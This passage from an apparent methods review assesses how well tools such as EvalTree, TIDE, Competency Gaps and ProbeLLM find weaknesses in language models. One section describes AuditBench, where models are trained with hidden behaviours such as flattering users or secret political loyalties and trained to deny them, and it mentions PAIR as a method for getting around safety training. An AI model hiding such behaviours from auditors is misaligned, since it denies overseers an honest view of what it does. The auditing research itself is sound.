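| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

QualEval covered almost everything because its descriptions were broad. One was "Solving linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations, including factoring and roots", while one of EvalTree's mentioned Vieta's formulas. For most profile lengths from 1 to 20, EvalTree's F1 was higher than the best F1 that either of the other two methods achieved at any length. The ranking was the same when the team calculated the scores on separate questions.

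TextDiff had an unfair advantage because it chose its final weaknesses with the same model and prompt that the judge used for scoring. EvalTree still scored higher, which makes its lead more convincing. But EvalTree also depends on GPT-4o mini to name the skills, so it may share some of the judge's biases.

The precision formula is more lenient than SpotCheck's. A reported weakness that merges two invented ones can have perfect precision, because a question counts if it involves any invented weakness. Near-duplicate descriptions also count separately. Four of EvalTree's ten descriptions were about prime numbers or factors, so if those four are precise, they raise the average without revealing four different problems. Recall limits how much a method can gain this way.

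### Training on the reported weaknesses

In the third assessment, GPT-4o mini wrote 128 training problems aimed at each method's reported weaknesses. With EvalTree's profile, Llama's accuracy on MATH rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, and that of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a coding model, rose from 29.2% to 36.9% on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. These gains were larger than those with TextDiff, QualEval or a general description of the benchmark. On MATH, the gain was 2.5 times as large as with the general description.

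This shows that the profile was useful for choosing training data, but as with repairs to image models, it doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct. The general strategy used one description for all the problems, while EvalTree's profile had nine for MATH, so some of EvalTree's advantage may have come from more varied problems. The comparisons with TextDiff and QualEval partly address this, because all three profiles were the same length, but nine skills picked at random from the tree would have been a useful control.

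EvalTree also reports results from building its tree with a different clustering algorithm. Accuracy was about the same on MATH (52.9%) but 3.5 points lower on DS-1000 (33.4%). A ranking based on one training task could therefore depend on a detail of the method that makes little difference on another.

### A rerun on newer models

*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran all three methods on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using four benchmarks. It measured how far a model's accuracy on new questions in the reported weak areas fell below its overall score. EvalTree found a larger drop than QualEval in 14 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs, and a larger drop than TextDiff in 12. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, TextDiff did better than EvalTree for all five models.

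EvalTree's lead is therefore much less consistent than it appeared in the original experiments. The team's own method, TIDE, beat EvalTree in 19 of the 20 combinations. TIDE also builds a tree, but a language model proposes several ways to split the questions, and TIDE picks the one that best separates them by the tested models' scores. This result calls for the usual caution because TIDE's designers ran the test.

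TIDE also uses a rank correlation to measure whether the most serious weaknesses in one half of the data are also the most serious in the other half. Short lists can easily score well by chance. With four weaknesses, a random order gives a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six.

Small groups of questions can make differences between models look larger than they are. Chen and colleagues highlight a contract-law result in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%. With nine questions, those scores would be seven and eight correct answers. The comparisons in the rerun didn't use models with known weaknesses, so they can't show how many weaknesses each method missed.

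### Competency Gaps

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Competency Gaps. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Each feature, or concept, has an automatically written label, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

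For each concept *c*, the method averages the model's scores on a benchmark, giving more weight to questions that activate the concept more strongly:

score(*c*) = Σᵢ *mᵢsᵢ* / Σᵢ *sᵢ*,

where *mᵢ* is the model's score on question *i* and *sᵢ* is the concept's average activation on it. If the activation is 0.8 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 on one it gets right, the score is 0.2. The method then averages the scores across benchmarks.

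For Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks, the lowest-scoring concepts included politely rejecting inappropriate requests, dates and times, palindromes and the addition sign. Several of these match weaknesses that other researchers had already described, which Bohacek and colleagues cite as evidence that the method works.

This is a weak test because the dictionary contains more than 45,000 concepts, so the bottom of the ranking would probably include a few familiar problems even if the method ranked concepts poorly. A stronger test would fix a list of known weaknesses in advance, then count how many the method finds and how many of its other findings are false. The main experiments include no such list and no planted faults.

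The team also repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out 20% of the questions, and the scores barely changed. This shows that the scores are stable, but it doesn't show that they are right. When the team removed the questions most closely linked to the lowest-scoring concepts, the median score rose by 1.3%. That increase was almost guaranteed, because removing questions on which a model does badly tends to raise its score.

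Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may score low because it appears in hard questions. The addition sign, for example, may be active in difficult algebra problems that the model gets wrong for other reasons. Evaluators could check for this by comparing the model with others on the same questions, or by writing easy questions that activate the concept.

### ProbeLLM

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for weaknesses that existing benchmarks don't cover. It starts with questions from a benchmark and has GPT-5.2 write more, some exploring unfamiliar topics and others making small changes to an earlier question.

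The search builds a tree of questions and expands the one with the highest value of

(share of its follow-up questions that caused errors) + β√(log *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the search has tried this question, *N* is the number of times it has tried the question above it in the tree, and β sets how much to favour neglected questions. ProbeLLM then clusters the errors and has a language model describe each cluster, using similar questions that the tested model got right to show where the weakness ends.

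Llama 3.1 8B made errors on 71–90% of ProbeLLM's questions, depending on the benchmark ProbeLLM started from. The range was 38–67% for AutoDetect, an earlier method for finding weaknesses, and 35–46% for PAIR, a method designed to get around a model's safety training. ProbeLLM also found 19 clusters of errors, compared with 4 among the errors on existing benchmarks.

A high error rate shows that the search is efficient, but the search could reach a high rate by asking variations of a single hard question. The number of clusters is also hard to interpret. The two sets contain almost the same number of clustered errors (about 240), but ProbeLLM's clusters are smaller. A dozen variations of one question would form a small, tight cluster, so 19 clusters need not mean 19 different weaknesses.

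Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed that the questions were good, the judge was reliable and the descriptions were useful. This review is better support than the error rates alone. But the main experiments don't test whether ProbeLLM finds a deliberately planted fault, so the share of weaknesses it misses is unknown.

Similar questions apply to tools that detect errors in AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports 1,244 failures in 347 generated environments and 536 descriptions of what went wrong, such as planning an action without carrying it out. If each failure supports only one description, each description is based on an average of 2.3 failures, which is little evidence that a problem is systematic.

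*CASPER* ranks groups of coding tasks by how likely an AI system is to do worse on them after a change. The researchers can check this ranking against what happened, without planting faults. CASPER did better than a random ranking, although this tests how well it predicts new failures rather than how well it finds existing ones.

### Simulated results or faults trained into a model?

The closest 2026 equivalent to SpotCheck for language models is *AuditBench*. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or having secret political loyalties. The models are also trained not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools.

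The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Behaviours that models had learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and training the models more thoroughly not to confess made the behaviours harder to find.

However, *AuditBench* tests a different ability from the one EvalTree requires. A tool that can uncover a secret loyalty may not detect that a model is bad at geometric probability. Researchers could test EvalTree or ProbeLLM in the same way by training models to fail on particular kinds of question.

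Simulated results require far fewer resources and give researchers full control, as simulated predictions did for image models. Researchers can simulate a model with ten weaknesses, or with none to measure how often a method raises a false alarm. Repantis and colleagues ran simulations with and without weaknesses to test JANUS, which checks proposed error patterns. When they shuffled the errors from one public benchmark so that no real patterns remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% for a standard statistical correction. When they planted one pattern with a gap of 10 percentage points, JANUS confirmed it in less than 4% of trials at the sample sizes they had used. EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of branches it tests, so a simulation with no weaknesses would be a useful check on it.

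As with image models, the drawback is that the errors are more uniform than real ones, because every question affected by a given weakness has the same chance of a wrong answer.

Competency Gaps could use the same kind of simulation because it needs only the model's internal activity and a score for each question. Researchers could keep the real activity and simulate the scores. ProbeLLM needs a model that can answer new questions, so a fixed table of simulated results would not be enough.

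A model with a fault trained into it produces real answers, but the fault can spread to related skills. For example, a model trained to misuse Vieta's formulas might get worse at all algebra. A method that reported "algebra" would then be right, even though the list of planted faults included only Vieta's formulas. Researchers would have to measure the model's accuracy on related skills before using the list as the correct answer.

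A third option is to use groups that people have already labelled. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* does this for toxic comments. On several groups, the best methods identified members with competitive accuracy after seeing 2–10% of the labels. Using existing groups avoids invented errors but limits the test to groups that someone thought to label.

### When the judge is wrong

A simulation can hide the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly counts some questions about ordinary probability as geometric probability. A real model that is weak only at geometric probability would do better on these extra questions, so its measured accuracy on geometric probability would be too high. In the simulation, the judge's classification determines which questions the model fails, so accuracy is equally low on the extra questions and doesn't reveal the mistake. A method can then score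 well by agreeing with the judge. Using one model to plant the weaknesses and another to score the profiles would help, as would having people check a sample of the matches.

Human or model graders can also make a model appear to have a weakness it doesn't have. Zeng and colleagues ran EvalTree on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4 ranked far below much weaker models in one branch, about communication on sensitive subjects. About 20% of the requests in that branch were toxic, compared with 5% overall. When only one answer was toxic, voters there preferred it 87% of the time. EvalTree had found a real pattern in the votes, but it arose because GPT-4 refused toxic requests, not because it communicated badly.

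Methods that write their own questions are even more exposed to this problem. In ProbeLLM's main experiments, GPT-5.2 writes the question, produces the reference answer using web searches and code, and judges the tested model's response. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct response counts as an error.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 generated questions have a wrong answer key, and the tested model fails 10% of the rest. The evaluation would report 50 false errors and 95 real ones, so about a third of the reported errors would be false. A better model that fails only 2% of the rest would make 19 real errors, and 72% of its reported errors would be false. The search could increase the share of false errors, because it writes more questions wherever it finds errors. If GPT-5.2 repeats a mistake across similar questions, the false errors will form a cluster with a clear description.

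The opposite mistake, counting a wrong response as correct, is harder to detect. It happens when GPT-5.2 and the tested model share a false belief, so the response matches an answer key that is also wrong. An answer key from an independent source could reveal the weakness, but more questions of the same kind wouldn't.
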